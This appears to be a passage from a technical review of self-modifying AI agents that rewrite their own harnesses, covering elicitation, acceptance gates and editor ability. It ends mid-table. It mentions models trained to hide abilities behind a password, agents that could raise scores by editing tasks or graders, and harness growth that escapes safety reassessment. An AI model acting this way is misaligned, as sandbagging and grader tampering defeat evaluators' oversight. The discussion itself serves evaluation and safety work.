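Yang and colleagues explain the gains by what they call recoverable defects. A defect is recoverable if it meets two conditions. The run would plausibly have succeeded had the agent acted differently at a step it could already carry out, and a rule written in advance could have prevented the mistake. They found three common kinds:

- The agent edits a test file. The grader later adds its own hidden tests to the same file, the two changes collide, no test runs, and a correct fix scores zero.
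- The agent submits code that doesn't compile.
- The agent submits a patch without running the test that the patch should pass.

With Haiku in C++, 16 of the 18 failures in the first batch were collisions with the hidden tests. The editor added a rule against changing test files, and the score on the 20 learning tasks rose from 10% to 62.5%. In the second round, the editor added a hook that reminded the solver to build the project and run the failing test before submitting, and the score rose to 72.5%. A third edit extended the ban to another type of file, but the loop discarded it because the score didn't improve.

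Across the grid, results on 256 held-out tasks improved when the evolved harness replaced the seed. In 88% of these tasks, the seed run had edited a test file or broken the build. Combinations with more of these defects also gained more, with a correlation of 0.81. The 88% would be more convincing if compared with the rate for tasks that stayed unsolved, because a defect that appears in almost every run will also appear in almost every task that improved. Some of the improvements are also luck. GPT-5-mini improved on 33 tasks although its average score barely moved, so it must have got worse on roughly as many.

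In 81% of the recovered tasks, the seed run had edited a test file. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a serious mistake mainly because of how the benchmark grades patches. Elsewhere, adding a test is often good practice. The result is strong evidence that Haiku could already fix most of these bugs. But the harness also gave it a fact about the grader that it could not have known, so "drawing out ability" is only part of what happened. Adding one sentence to the seed prompt might have closed much of the gap before the loop began.

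### The two regions without gains

Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of gains in Python to the solvers' habits. Their detectors found a defect in only 5.6% of Python runs, the lowest rate of any language, so the loop had little to correct. But one of the two detectors can't fire in Python, because it checks for failed builds and Python has no build step.

GPT-5-mini also produced few of these defects. The memory it wrote contained no rule about test files, although the other models put one first in theirs. In most of its remaining failures, it failed to find the faulty code or write a correct fix, and a general rule can't do either for it. Yang and colleagues proposed both explanations after seeing the results, which they describe as consistent with their account rather than as tests of it.

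Another possible explanation is that GPT-5-mini had a gap but failed to find it as an editor, since the same model always served as analyser, editor and solver in the main grid. However, the hand-built harness mini-SWE-agent, which Live-SWE-agent also started from, raised Haiku's average by 30 points over the seed, DeepSeek's by 16 and GPT-5-mini's by less than 3. GPT-5-mini's small gain even with a harness written by people supports the claim that it had little to recover. C may be an exception, because GPT-5-mini reached 46.7% there with mini-SWE-agent and 36.7% with its own harness, but the difference is three tasks out of 30.

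A seed score can also be a poor measure of ability. With the seed, Haiku averaged 26% and GPT-5-mini 33%, which would rank Haiku as the weaker model. In the harnesses they evolved for themselves, Haiku averaged 75% and GPT-5-mini 35%.

Yang and colleagues compared different editors in one combination, with DeepSeek as the solver in Go. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B produced harnesses that scored within about two points of DeepSeek's own. The standard deviation for this combination was about nine points, so the test could not have detected a moderate difference between editors.

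### Does a harness ever add something new?

If harness edits only draw out existing ability, most of their content should be familiar to the model. Yang and colleagues condensed the lessons from all languages into ten general rules, such as keeping changes small and checking that the code compiles. They removed every build command and file name, then gave the rules to DeepSeek. In Go and JavaScript, the rules worked as well as the harness DeepSeek had evolved for that language. In Java and C++, the rules recovered about two-thirds of the evolved harness's gain, and in TypeScript about half.

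In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether the loop could learn a fact that general good practice would not supply. They put an obstacle in the environment so that running the failing test produced an error message naming the remedy. The useful lesson was that remedy, but the loop wrote its usual advice about checking one's work, and the score did not improve. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loop installs known good habits, and they say they have no evidence that it discovers new facts. The evidence for this conclusion is thin because the solver already scored above 75% with the obstacle in place. It may have been reading the error and getting past the obstacle on its own, leaving little for a written lesson to add.

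It is also unclear what counts as ability the model already has. Because the weights never change, anything the model does in any harness could count. Yang and colleagues report that they found no repair the model couldn't have produced without the harness, but they don't specify what such a repair would look like. To rule anything out, the view needs a measure of existing ability that doesn't depend on the evolved harness. One possible measure is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in many attempts with the seed.

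### What a failed test can show

Yang and colleagues also moved harnesses between languages. DeepSeek scored 44% in TypeScript with the seed and 63.5% with its own TypeScript harness. With a harness evolved for JavaScript, a closely related language, its score fell to about zero, judging by the share of the gain they report. They explain that the JavaScript harness told the agent to run the tests but didn't tell it to check data types, which the TypeScript grader does. That can't be the whole explanation, because the seed didn't tell the agent to check types either. Anyone who had tested DeepSeek only in the JavaScript harness might have concluded that it couldn't fix TypeScript bugs.

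A failed test shows that a model did not do something under certain conditions, which is weaker than showing that it can't. Evaluators call the work of finding better conditions elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, defines elicitation in its *Best Practice* (2026) for automated tests as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities in order to measure them at a level relevant to the test's purpose. The Network warns that testing a model with an unsuitable prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

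If researchers have tried the conditions c₁ to cₙ, then what they know about the model's ability A is

A ≥ max(S(c₁), S(c₂), …, S(cₙ))

if the scores are free of error. A new condition can raise this lower bound but never lower it, and it never turns the bound into an upper limit. Statistics help only within one condition. If a model fails all of 60 independent attempts, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 5%, but it could be anything under others.

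The test itself may also be at fault. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, wrote their own program to score patches for 50 bug reports. Before using it, they ran it on the known correct patches, and 23 of the 50 failed because of errors in the scoring program. Without this check, they would have blamed the model for failing those 23 tasks even if its patches were correct.

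The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual ways to raise the lower bound, including prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and agent harnesses. It cites research in which such methods matched the performance gain from using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

A prompt sweep tries many wordings on the same tasks and keeps the one that scores best. Chance inflates the winner's score. If 20 wordings are equally good and each score has a standard error of five points, the top score will be about nine points too high on average, so researchers have to test the winner again on new tasks. If every wording fails, the result applies only to those wordings, which may share a wrong assumption about what the model needs.

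Soft prompts extend the search beyond words. They are sequences of numbers that training adjusts to get the best result from a model whose weights stay fixed. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) measured how accessible an ability is by how long a sequence was needed to draw it out. A very short sequence was enough to make the model repeat a single token, while performance at chess was still improving when the sequence was hundreds of tokens long. Even this search can miss an ability, because its results are sensitive to the training settings.

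**Better tools.** A tool can remove an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, as the image viewer did for GLM-5.3-Flash. But adding tools doesn't always improve performance. Yang and colleagues gave Haiku a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code, and after the loop had run, the agent solved 9.3% of the tasks, compared with 22.2% without the tool. Its run records suggest that the tool took up steps and attention. So a failure with many tools isn't necessarily stronger evidence of inability than a failure with few.

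Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, can reveal an ability that no prompt has brought out. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested this with models trained to hide an ability unless the user gives a password. Of the methods it tried for bringing out the ability without the password, fine-tuning worked best. But fine-tuning results are hard to interpret. The training may have taught the skill instead of revealing it, and if the model still fails, there may have been too few examples or the settings may have been wrong.

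If a method has reliably found abilities that researchers hid in models on purpose, its failure to find an ability in another model is stronger evidence that the model lacks it. This is still not proof, because an ability hidden by training may be easier or harder to recover than one that was never prominent.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there is always another way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. For dangerous abilities, its standard is the effort a motivated attacker would make. A similar standard would suit self-modification. It matters more to developers whether a reasonable amount of work would make GPT-5.6 Luna a good editor than whether any conceivable prompt could.

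By this standard, the failures behind the capability view establish only a lower bound on editing ability. GPT-3.5, GPT-5-Nano and, in the five-benchmark experiment, Luna each failed under a single set of instructions that had not been tuned for the weaker model. But the claim that a better prompt would have made them succeed is also unproven until someone finds that prompt. If no failure could count against a model's ability, the elicitation view would be impossible to refute. A failure after an equal and serious tuning effort for each model is reasonable, though not conclusive, evidence of a limit.

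### Why self-revision should level off

The elicitation view predicts that repeated self-modification will run out of gains, because each success leaves a smaller gap. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. Let V(z) be the quality of an agent's current draft z, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that round t raises the expected quality by at least ηₜ. Since quality can't exceed 1, all the gains together can't exceed the room left at the start:

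η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

An agent that starts at 0.6 can gain 0.05 at most eight times. The gains must eventually shrink toward zero, though the formula doesn't determine how soon. The same argument works with any fixed ceiling in place of 1, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that such a ceiling exists when the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same.

They then apply the argument to an agent that can rewrite its harness while its weights stay fixed, using two assumptions. First, rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of solutions the agent can reach. For instance, an agent held up by a test that fails at random could write a script to isolate the test, and then check patches it couldn't check before. Second, the weights set a limit that no harness the model could build would exceed. Under these assumptions, the agent's performance eventually levels off, but it can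 jump before then whenever a new tool brings more solutions within reach.

The algebra is correct, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues verified it with a proof-checking program. But its terms are difficult to interpret for real agents.

Any score with a maximum will level off, whether or not the set of reachable solutions is growing, so a benchmark score that flattens near 100% is not evidence that the set is fixed. The proof doesn't apply to measures without a maximum, such as how much work a program does per second, unless something else limits them.

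The paper defines the final ceiling as the quality of the best draft the model can reach, not as an average over tasks. A model that can solve one easy task perfectly therefore has a ceiling of 1, however many other tasks it fails. The paper's claim that picking the best answer from several agents can't beat the best single agent depends on the same definition. The claim is false for ordinary pass rates. If two agents each solve a different half of the tasks, each scores 50%, but someone who always picks the right answer scores 100%.

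The second assumption also requires that the agent rely only on its own weights. It fails if the harness can start a training run or call a stronger model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it used o1 for diagnosis.

The first assumption is harder to reconcile with the results of Yang and colleagues. If the evolved harnesses only made Haiku do reliably what it could already do occasionally, the set of reachable solutions did not grow, even though the score in Java rose from 3% to 83%. Suppose a harness raises a model's success rate on a task from one in 50 attempts to four in five. That is a large difference on a single attempt, but over 200 attempts the model would solve the task at least once 98% of the time with the old harness and almost always with the new one. Whether the new harness has made a solution reachable therefore depends on how many attempts the model is allowed.

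Neither assumption has been measured. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked instead at whether current agents level off. They had Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 revise their patches for 55 bug reports over four rounds. Over the three rounds of revision, the average gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for Sonnet, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for Haiku. But work on a task stopped once its tests passed, so solved tasks added zeros to the average and the tasks that remained were increasingly the harder ones. The harness also stayed the same throughout, so the figures don't show how harness improvement slows down.

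The amount of changed code also tended to fall from one commit to the next in 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. Human programmers showed the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that levelling off may simply be how editing works, with large changes first and polishing later.

They propose an experiment but did not run it. It would give one fixed model increasingly capable harnesses: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that lets the agent write and keep tools. For each harness, researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts. If that share stayed the same in all four, the first assumption would be wrong for these harnesses. The share would also provide an independent test of existing ability, which the elicitation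 view lacks.

### Reassessment after harness changes

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use the argument to criticise the safety frameworks of leading AI developers. These frameworks require tests with good harnesses, but they schedule new assessments mainly around training. By their account, Google DeepMind reassesses after a completed post-training run, and Anthropic does so after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that also accounts for better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements. An agent that rewrites its harness between two assessments does not trigger a new one under either framework. OpenAI's framework comes closer to addressing this case. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability and also covers agent systems that substantially advance the frontier of capability, though whether a system does so is a matter of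 judgment.

They propose monitoring whether an agent is expanding its own harness and reassessing it when it does, even if nobody has retrained the model. The elicitation view supports this even without their theory. In Java, Haiku scored 51.4% in mini-SWE-agent and 82.9% in its own harness after three rounds of editing, so an assessment that used mini-SWE-agent, a respectable hand-built harness, would have missed 31.5 points.

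Deciding which changes should trigger a new assessment is difficult. A self-modifying agent may change its harness in every round, and most changes do little. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit they have no clear test for when an action enlarges what an agent can reach. For example, running a newly written unit test is ordinary work, but it also lets the agent check patches it couldn't check before. They also expect their criterion to produce false alarms, since a harness can grow without bringing lasting gains. A more practical trigger might be a preset rise in the agent's score on a fixed set of tasks. The agent would have to be unable to edit those tasks or their grader, because otherwise it could raise its score without improving.

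## Whether a better procedure can replace a better editor

GPT-5.6 Luna failed as an editor in a loop that accepted any harness able to run. Nobody has repeated that experiment with a stricter loop, so it is unclear whether a better procedure would have made up for a weak editor. Two studies seem to disagree about how much the editor matters. Lin and colleagues compared seven editors and found that the average gains from their edits differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, which suggests that the choice of editor hardly matters. Xu found that the weaker model in each family gained less from editing its own harness, and Luna's score fell by more than nine points.

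### Why the two results differ

The experiments had little in common beyond the basic loop.

| | Lin and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| What the editor could change | Skills, and on MCP-Atlas also the system prompt and memory notes | All the harness code outside a small fixed interface |
| Advice on the size of edits | Prefer small, targeted updates | Reshape the harness freely and explore boldly |
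| Evidence | A structured record of the latest batch, from one benchmark | Complete files from 60 runs on five benchmarks |
| Test of each edit | None described | The new harness had to run |
| Who used the result | Three fixed solvers, usually different models from the editor | The editor itself, for tasks and for later editing |
| Score | Average over all batches, including the early ones | Held-out tasks after the last round |
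| Repeats of the editing process | None reported | Three for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each other model |

Neither experiment compared scores before accepting an edit, so an acceptance gate can't explain the conflict. A wider range of ability in Xu's experiment can't explain it either, because Sol and Luna scored within five points of each other in Codex, while Lin and colleagues tested editors ranging from a 9-billion-parameter model to Claude Opus 4.6.

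The parts open to editing are a more likely cause. A skill is a page of advice that the solver may never open, but control code runs at every step, whether or not it helps. Lin and colleagues tested 90 combinations of editor, solver and benchmark, and the largest loss was 2.3 points, or two tasks out of 86. If bad edits can do so little damage, good and bad editors will look similar. Averaging over all the batches also hides damage, because a harmful edit in a late batch affects only part of the score.

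But access to the code can't be the whole explanation, because Luna had the same access in the Terminal-Bench trials that raised its score. The mixture of evidence from five benchmarks and the lower reasoning effort may have contributed to the later failure.

The effects of the remaining differences are untested, and no one has put the same editors through both designs. Xu's prompt encouraged bold changes, while Lin and colleagues' prompt encouraged small ones. This difference may matter more for an editor with poor judgment. Xu's editors also worked inside the harness they were changing, so one bad edit could have led to another. For example, code that deleted Luna's history during tasks could also have deleted records Luna was reading in its next editing session. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the editors' workspace stayed the same whatever they wrote.

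### What repeated attempts can achieve

With an acceptance gate, the editor no longer has to judge its own work. It only has to write a useful edit occasionally.

Suppose that each attempt yields a useful edit with probability q and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one useful edit in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.12 and n = 10, the chance of at least one useful edit is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%. Reaching 95% takes 24 attempts, compared with five for an editor with q = 0.5. More attempts can therefore make up for a weaker editor, provided that q is above zero and the gate recognises a useful edit.

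Most of this cost comes from testing. Luna's five editing sessions cost about 50 cents in total, while the 300 task runs that supplied their evidence cost $42. At those prices, ten proposals from Luna would cost about a dollar to write and $84 to test on 60 tasks each.

Real attempts are rarely independent. SICA's model kept returning to variations on one caching idea, and a model that misreads a failure once may misread it every time. Suppose that the model never finds a useful edit for half of all harness faults, and succeeds in 24% of attempts on the other half. The average success rate is still 12%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is only 47%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%. More varied evidence or a different prompt might help with the faults that repeated attempts never fix.

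A gate also accepts or rejects a proposal as a whole. Luna's first edit added 130 lines that combined a useful limit on long outputs with the code that deleted old messages, so a gate could only have kept or rejected both. Testing small edits separately, as Self-Harness does, avoids this problem but requires more runs.

### How a noisy gate accepts lucky edits

The formula for P assumes that the gate never makes a mistake, but a harness can score higher only because the solver had a lucky run. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a variation of 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which corresponds to about 4.3 points on 60 tasks. The difference between two harnesses' scores then has a standard deviation of about 6 points.

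Suppose a useful edit adds 5 points, any other edit removes 3, and the gate keeps every edit with a higher measured score. A useful edit then passes about 80% of the time and a harmful one about 31%. Running each task ten times with each harness reduces the noise to about 1.9 points. The next table applies these figures to a weak and a strong editor.

| Useful proposals | Runs per task | Accepted edits that are useful | Average effect of an accepted edit |
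|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1 | 26% | −0.9 points |
| 12% | 10 | 70% | +2.6 points |
| 50% | 1 | 72% | +2.8 points |
| 50% | 10 | 95% | +4.6 points |

When the test runs each task once, the weak editor's edits that pass make the harness worse on average. The same test works well for the strong editor because far fewer of its proposals are harmful. A weak editor therefore needs both more attempts and a more accurate test of each one.

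More attempts also mean more lucky passes. If a useless edit passes with probability a, the chance that at least one of n useless edits passes is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. A test that passes only 5% of useless edits has a 40% chance of accepting at least one out of ten. The rule in Self-Harness passes a little more than a quarter of useless edits, which raises that chance to about 95%. Developers can guard against this by testing an accepted edit again on new tasks. Of the 13 methods that Xu compares, only HarnessBank uses a significance test to accept edits.

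A noisy gate would probably have stopped the worst of Luna's damage. If scores on a 60-task test have a standard deviation of 6 points, a harness that is 9 points worse passes a single test about 7% of the time. But one that is 3 points worse passes 31% of the time, so smaller mistakes could still have accumulated.

### Editors that organise their own work

*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents* (Xue and Yang, 2026) compared procedures that make most of the editor's decisions with one that leaves those decisions to the editor. The editor could change one skill, a text of instructions for the solver, but no code. Xue and Yang gave each procedure the same starting skill and data, and scored the final skill once on tasks not used in the editing.

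- SkillOpt follows a fixed sequence. It runs the solver on set batches, analyses successes and failures separately, allows only limited edits, and keeps an edit only if the score on a selection set rises.
- GEPA is an evolutionary search. The editor can rewrite the skill freely, but the program chooses which earlier version to develop, when to test it, and which versions to keep.
- Open-Ended Optimization (OEO) lets the editor decide what to inspect, when to run the solver, how to revise the skill, whether to return to an earlier version, and when to stop. The program still enforces the budget and hides the final tasks.

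The main comparison always used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the editor, with either GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, as the solver. The benchmarks were SearchQA (questions with search results as context), SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet tasks), OfficeQA (questions about documents) and LiveMathematicianBench, or LiveMath (advanced mathematics). The table shows the percentage of final tasks solved.

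| Benchmark and solver | Starting skill | SkillOpt | GEPA | OEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, Qwen3.5-4B | 66.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| SearchQA, GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| SpreadsheetBench, Qwen3.5-4B | 21.1 | 19.6 | – | 24.6 |
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.5 | 39.6 | 76.1 | – | 76.1 |
| OfficeQA, Qwen3.5-4B | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| OfficeQA, GPT-5.5 | 58.7 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 72.7 |
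| LiveMath, Qwen3.5-4B | 30.6 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| LiveMath, GPT-5.5 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

Xue and Yang exclude the GEPA results for SpreadsheetBench because they chose those versions afterwards. OEO won 12 of the other 14 comparisons, tied one and lost one. This overstates the evidence, since the 14 comparisons rest on only eight OEO runs and one win was by a single question out of 1,400. The safer conclusion is that GPT-5.5 did at least as well without a fixed pipeline, and much better on LiveMath when it edited its own skill. OEO used a median of 34% of SkillOpt's token budget for running the solver, although in three settings the editor used slightly more tokens than SkillOpt's budget allowed.

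Xue and Yang then kept Qwen3.5-4B as the solver and changed the editor. The starting scores were 30.6% on LiveMath and 66.9% on SearchQA.

| Editor | LiveMath, SkillOpt | LiveMath, OEO | SearchQA, SkillOpt | SearchQA, OEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.6 | No valid action | 65.8 | No valid action |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.9 | 49.2 | 71.6 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 72.2 | 75.1 |

Replacing the 27-billion-parameter editor with GPT-5.5 added only 2.4 and 0.6 points under SkillOpt, but 16.1 and 7.1 points under OEO. The choice of editor thus mattered much more under OEO, which left the editor to make most of the decisions that SkillOpt's procedure made for it. This could reconcile Lin and colleagues' results with Xu's, since Xu left far more to the editor.

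The comparison has weaknesses. Xue and Yang ran each combination once, and the 27-billion-parameter editor's shortfall under OEO on LiveMath was 12 questions out of 124. They also limited that editor's token budget under OEO to the amount GPT-5.5 had used, while SkillOpt kept its usual, larger budget for running the solver. A medium-strength editor might organise its own work better if it had more tokens to recover from mistakes.

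The smallest editor provides the clearest case of procedure replacing ability. In SkillOpt, Qwen3.5-4B raised its own LiveMath score by 25 points, about four-fifths of the gain it got when GPT-5.5 was the editor in the same pipeline. In OEO, the same model never produced an action that the program could execute, so its q for that interface was effectively zero. The OEO program did not repair invalid actions, so the format may have been part of the obstacle. SkillOpt raised q by taking over the sequence of steps, so a procedure can change the chance that an attempt succeeds as well as the number of attempts.

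Helping the smallest editor finish a run did not always improve the skill. On SearchQA, its SkillOpt run ended 1.1 points below the starting skill. With GPT-5.5 as the editor, SkillOpt also ended below the starting skill on SpreadsheetBench, solving 55 of 280 tasks instead of 59. SkillOpt accepts only edits that improve the score on the selection set, so in both cases the final skill had beaten the starting skill on that set but did worse on the final tasks. Chance could explain losses of this size, but they show that improving on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a gain on another.

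Xue and Yang also asked GPT-5.5 to rewrite the skill once, without showing it any examples or runs. The rewritten skills raised the SearchQA scores by 2.1 and 5.0 points but lowered the LiveMath scores by 3.2 and 4.0. So even a strong editor that can work without a fixed pipeline may need evidence from real attempts.

### Two legal agents with nearly the same score

Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, report that the same improvement loop brought two models to almost the same score on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 1,251 legal matters. For each matter, an agent reads source documents, writes a memo or other legal document, and is graded on a list of criteria. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, running in Codex, and Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code. Each model served as both solver and editor and started from an empty legal harness.

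In each of the experiment's ten steps, the agent attempted the same ten hard tasks and a separate evaluator graded the results. The editor then received anonymised descriptions of the failures and changed the skills, legal knowledge files or tools. The loop kept a new harness only if it beat the best earlier result. GPT-5.4-mini's best score rose from 45.3% to 55.8%, and Haiku finished within 0.4 points of that. Geng and Liu see this as evidence that the loop builds up a harness that transfers between models.

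The evidence for this is weak. The failures, the decisions about which edits to keep, and the final scores all came from the same ten tasks. The tasks have 545 criteria in total, so a difference of 0.4 points is about two criteria. Geng and Liu state that the raw scores moved by several points from one step to the next, so such close agreement is at least partly luck.

A best-so-far score can't fall, so it tends to rise even if the edits do nothing. The highest of ten random scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. With a standard deviation of 4 points, chance alone would produce a rise of about 6 points.

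The plots of individual tasks suggest that the loop keeps the best score for each task separately, which would make the effect larger. A task has about 55 criteria on average. If an agent passed each of them at random half the time, its score on the task would have a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and the best of ten attempts would be about 10.4 points above the average, close to the reported gain of 10.5 points. This doesn't show that the gain was due to chance, because real criteria aren't independent coin tosses, but the final harness needs a test on new tasks to check.

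Geng and Liu contrast the steady rise with the irregular effects of giving stronger agents more reasoning effort on the same ten tasks. But they compare a best-so-far score with raw scores for each effort setting. If they had also tracked the best score so far as effort increased, it would never have fallen either.

Even a reliable tie would not show that the procedure had made up for a difference in ability, because both models are small and neither is clearly the better editor. Their scores also didn't converge on the full benchmark. In their ordinary harnesses, Haiku passed 71.6% of the criteria and GPT-5.4-mini passed 68.2%. With the finished Parthenon harness, Haiku reached 77.8% and GPT-5.4-mini reached 82.0%. This comparison measures how well the models use a harness, but it gives no reason to expect different models to reach the same score with the same procedure.

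### Limits of the substitution

The best evidence that procedure can replace ability comes from loops that rerun tasks with few resources, score them automatically and require only small changes. A program can then do some of the editor's work, such as choosing what to examine, limiting an edit and comparing the results. Qwen3.5-4B improved its skill this way in SkillOpt, and Self-Harness helped another small Qwen model similarly by sorting failures and running a regression test. Most of their successful edits were short instructions. No experiment has shown that a gate enables a weak editor to write complex control code, such as code that manages an agent's history.

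A gate also protects only against the kinds of failure its tasks test for. Before Sol made the edit that broke one category of GAIA2 tasks, Xu had rerun 20 earlier tasks to help Sol avoid such damage, but none belonged to that category. A gate with those 20 tasks would not have caught the fault however many times it ran them. Either the designer has to anticipate which abilities an edit might damage, or the editor has to identify them.

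The cost of testing edits can become a limit well before the editor stops producing useful ones. Testing ten of Luna's proposals with ten runs on each of 60 tasks would take 6,000 runs, or about $840 at the average price in Xu's experiment. One of Sol's editing sessions cost about $3 to $5. Sol's edits would need testing too, but if more of them were useful, fewer attempts and runs would be enough. A developer who only wants a better harness for Luna might therefore save money by using Sol as the editor, although this would no longer be self-modification.

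A strong editor may lose more than it gains from a procedure built for weaker ones. On LiveMath, GPT-5.5 improved its own score by 11 points with SkillOpt and by 30 when it organised the work itself. Developers who switch to a stronger editor may therefore have to make the procedure less strict to get much of the benefit.

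## Which abilities an agent needs to improve its own code

Improving a harness takes at least four abilities: working out why runs failed, thinking of a change that would help, writing it correctly, and judging from the results whether to keep it. A model can be good at some of these and poor at others. GPT-3.5 fell short at coding, SICA's model at finding ideas, and GPT-5.6 Luna at diagnosis. The claim that capability is the limit is therefore vague until someone says which ability is missing.

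Which ability is weakest also matters. Suppose an editor finds the real cause of a failure 40% of the time, then thinks of a suitable fix 80% of the time, and writes it correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of a useful edit is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 29%. Perfect coding would raise this only to 32%, while doubling its success at diagnosis would raise it to 58%. A better score on a coding benchmark might therefore be a poor predictor of how well a model improves itself.

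### Edits based on comparisons

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, concentrate on diagnosis. (They are a different team from the one that studied skill loading in *Lost in Implicit Routing*.) Their system, MGM, extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, in which the editor sees a single failed run before each edit. MGM keeps this kind of edit and adds two that compare runs, all with names from biology:

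- **Clonal mutation.** The editor reads one failed run and changes the agent to prevent similar failures.
- **Reaction-norm mutation.** The editor reads the same agent's runs on two different tasks, at least one of them a failure, and looks for a pattern that reveals a general weakness.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization.** The editor reads runs of the same task by agents from two branches of the archive's family tree. If only one agent solved it, the editor works out what that agent did differently and adapts the behaviour for the failing agent. If both failed, the editor compares their mistakes and changes the agent with the better record.

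The comparisons use only test runs that the system has already recorded. When all three kinds of edit are possible, MGM chooses clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the other two 45% of the time.

Agents in several branches failed a JavaScript exercise about queens on a chessboard. One branch later produced an agent that solved it, after an edit that made the agent treat the tests as an exact specification of function names, expected values and error messages. Hybridization transferred this behavior to another branch, and the resulting agent also solved the exercise.

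### The chance of a successful fix

To explain why comparisons should help, Liu and colleagues model a harness as a list of L small parts, each either right or wrong. A task depends on k of these parts, and the agent solves it only if all k are right. A failure therefore shows that at least one of the k parts is wrong, but not which.

Let C be the set of parts the editor suspects after reading the evidence, and M the set of parts that are truly faulty. The editor picks one suspect at random. If the part is faulty, the editor repairs it with probability s. The chance of a successful fix is then

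P(fix) = s × |C ∩ M| / |C|

The fraction is the share of suspected parts that are faulty. With one faulty part among five suspected parts, the chance is 0.2s. If a second run rules out three of the working parts, two suspected parts remain and the chance rises to 0.5s.

Better evidence thus raises the chance of success in proportion to the editor's repair skill, s. An editor with s = 0.4 and two suspects has a 20% chance of success, the same as an editor with s = 1 and five suspects. But evidence can't raise the chance above s, so an editor that can never carry out a repair gains nothing from it.

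For reaction-norm mutation, suppose that the same single fault caused both failures. The suspects are then the parts that both tasks need. If the tasks otherwise depend on unrelated parts, the expected number of suspects is

1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1)

With 100 parts and five per task, this is about 1.16, and the chance of a fix is at least 0.86s. For hybridization, if the comparison leaves c faulty parts and h working parts as possible causes, the chance of a fix is s × c / (c + h).

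The assumption that the tasks need unrelated parts is optimistic, because most bug-fixing tasks require an agent to search a repository, edit files and run tests. Two failures may therefore share most of their possible causes. If two tasks share four of their five parts, comparing them raises the chance only from 0.2s to 0.25s.

Liu and colleagues state four further conditions. Each failure must have only a few causes, the failures being compared must share a weakness, the reference run must be informative, and the editor must be able to use the comparison. The last condition makes it hard to credit the procedure alone. The procedure supplies the two runs, but the model acting as editor has to read them and rule out parts that didn't cause the failure. A weak model may rule out none of the five parts, or may rule out the faulty one by mistake, which reduces the chance of a fix to zero. Both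 factors in the formula therefore depend partly on the editor.

The team also ran simulations in which a comparison made a fix up to twice as likely. MGM beat HGM whenever comparisons had an advantage and performed about the same when they had none. Because the researchers set the advantage themselves, the simulations show only how it would accumulate over many edits. Evidence that comparisons actually provide an advantage has to come from real agents.

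Those experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as both editor and solver. HGM and MGM each had 200 task runs and 24 edits, and neither let the agents see the private tests or their results. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Seed harness | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, with the harness evolved on Polyglot | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
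| SWE-bench Multilingual, with the harness evolved on Polyglot | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

MGM leads by only three tasks on SWE-bench Verified but by nine on Polyglot. The harness it evolved on Polyglot solved 210 of the benchmark's 225 tasks, so the result extended beyond the small set used for editing. The gains on the other two benchmarks also suggest that some edits addressed general weaknesses.

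It is less clear that the two kinds of comparison caused these gains. HGM, which has neither, scored 77.9% on Polyglot. MGM scored 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. Adding only hybridization to HGM therefore raised the result by one task, and adding only reaction-norm mutation lowered it by two, while adding both raised it by nine. According to the theory, each should help on its own. They may work much better together, but Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a lucky run could also explain part of the difference.

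### A coding specialist and a general model

Liu and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench Verified experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model specialised for programming. It has 80 billion parameters and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion, though both use only about 3 billion per token. If self-modification were just another coding task, one might expect the larger, specialised model to do better.

| Percentage score | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
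|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 74.5 | 86.0 |
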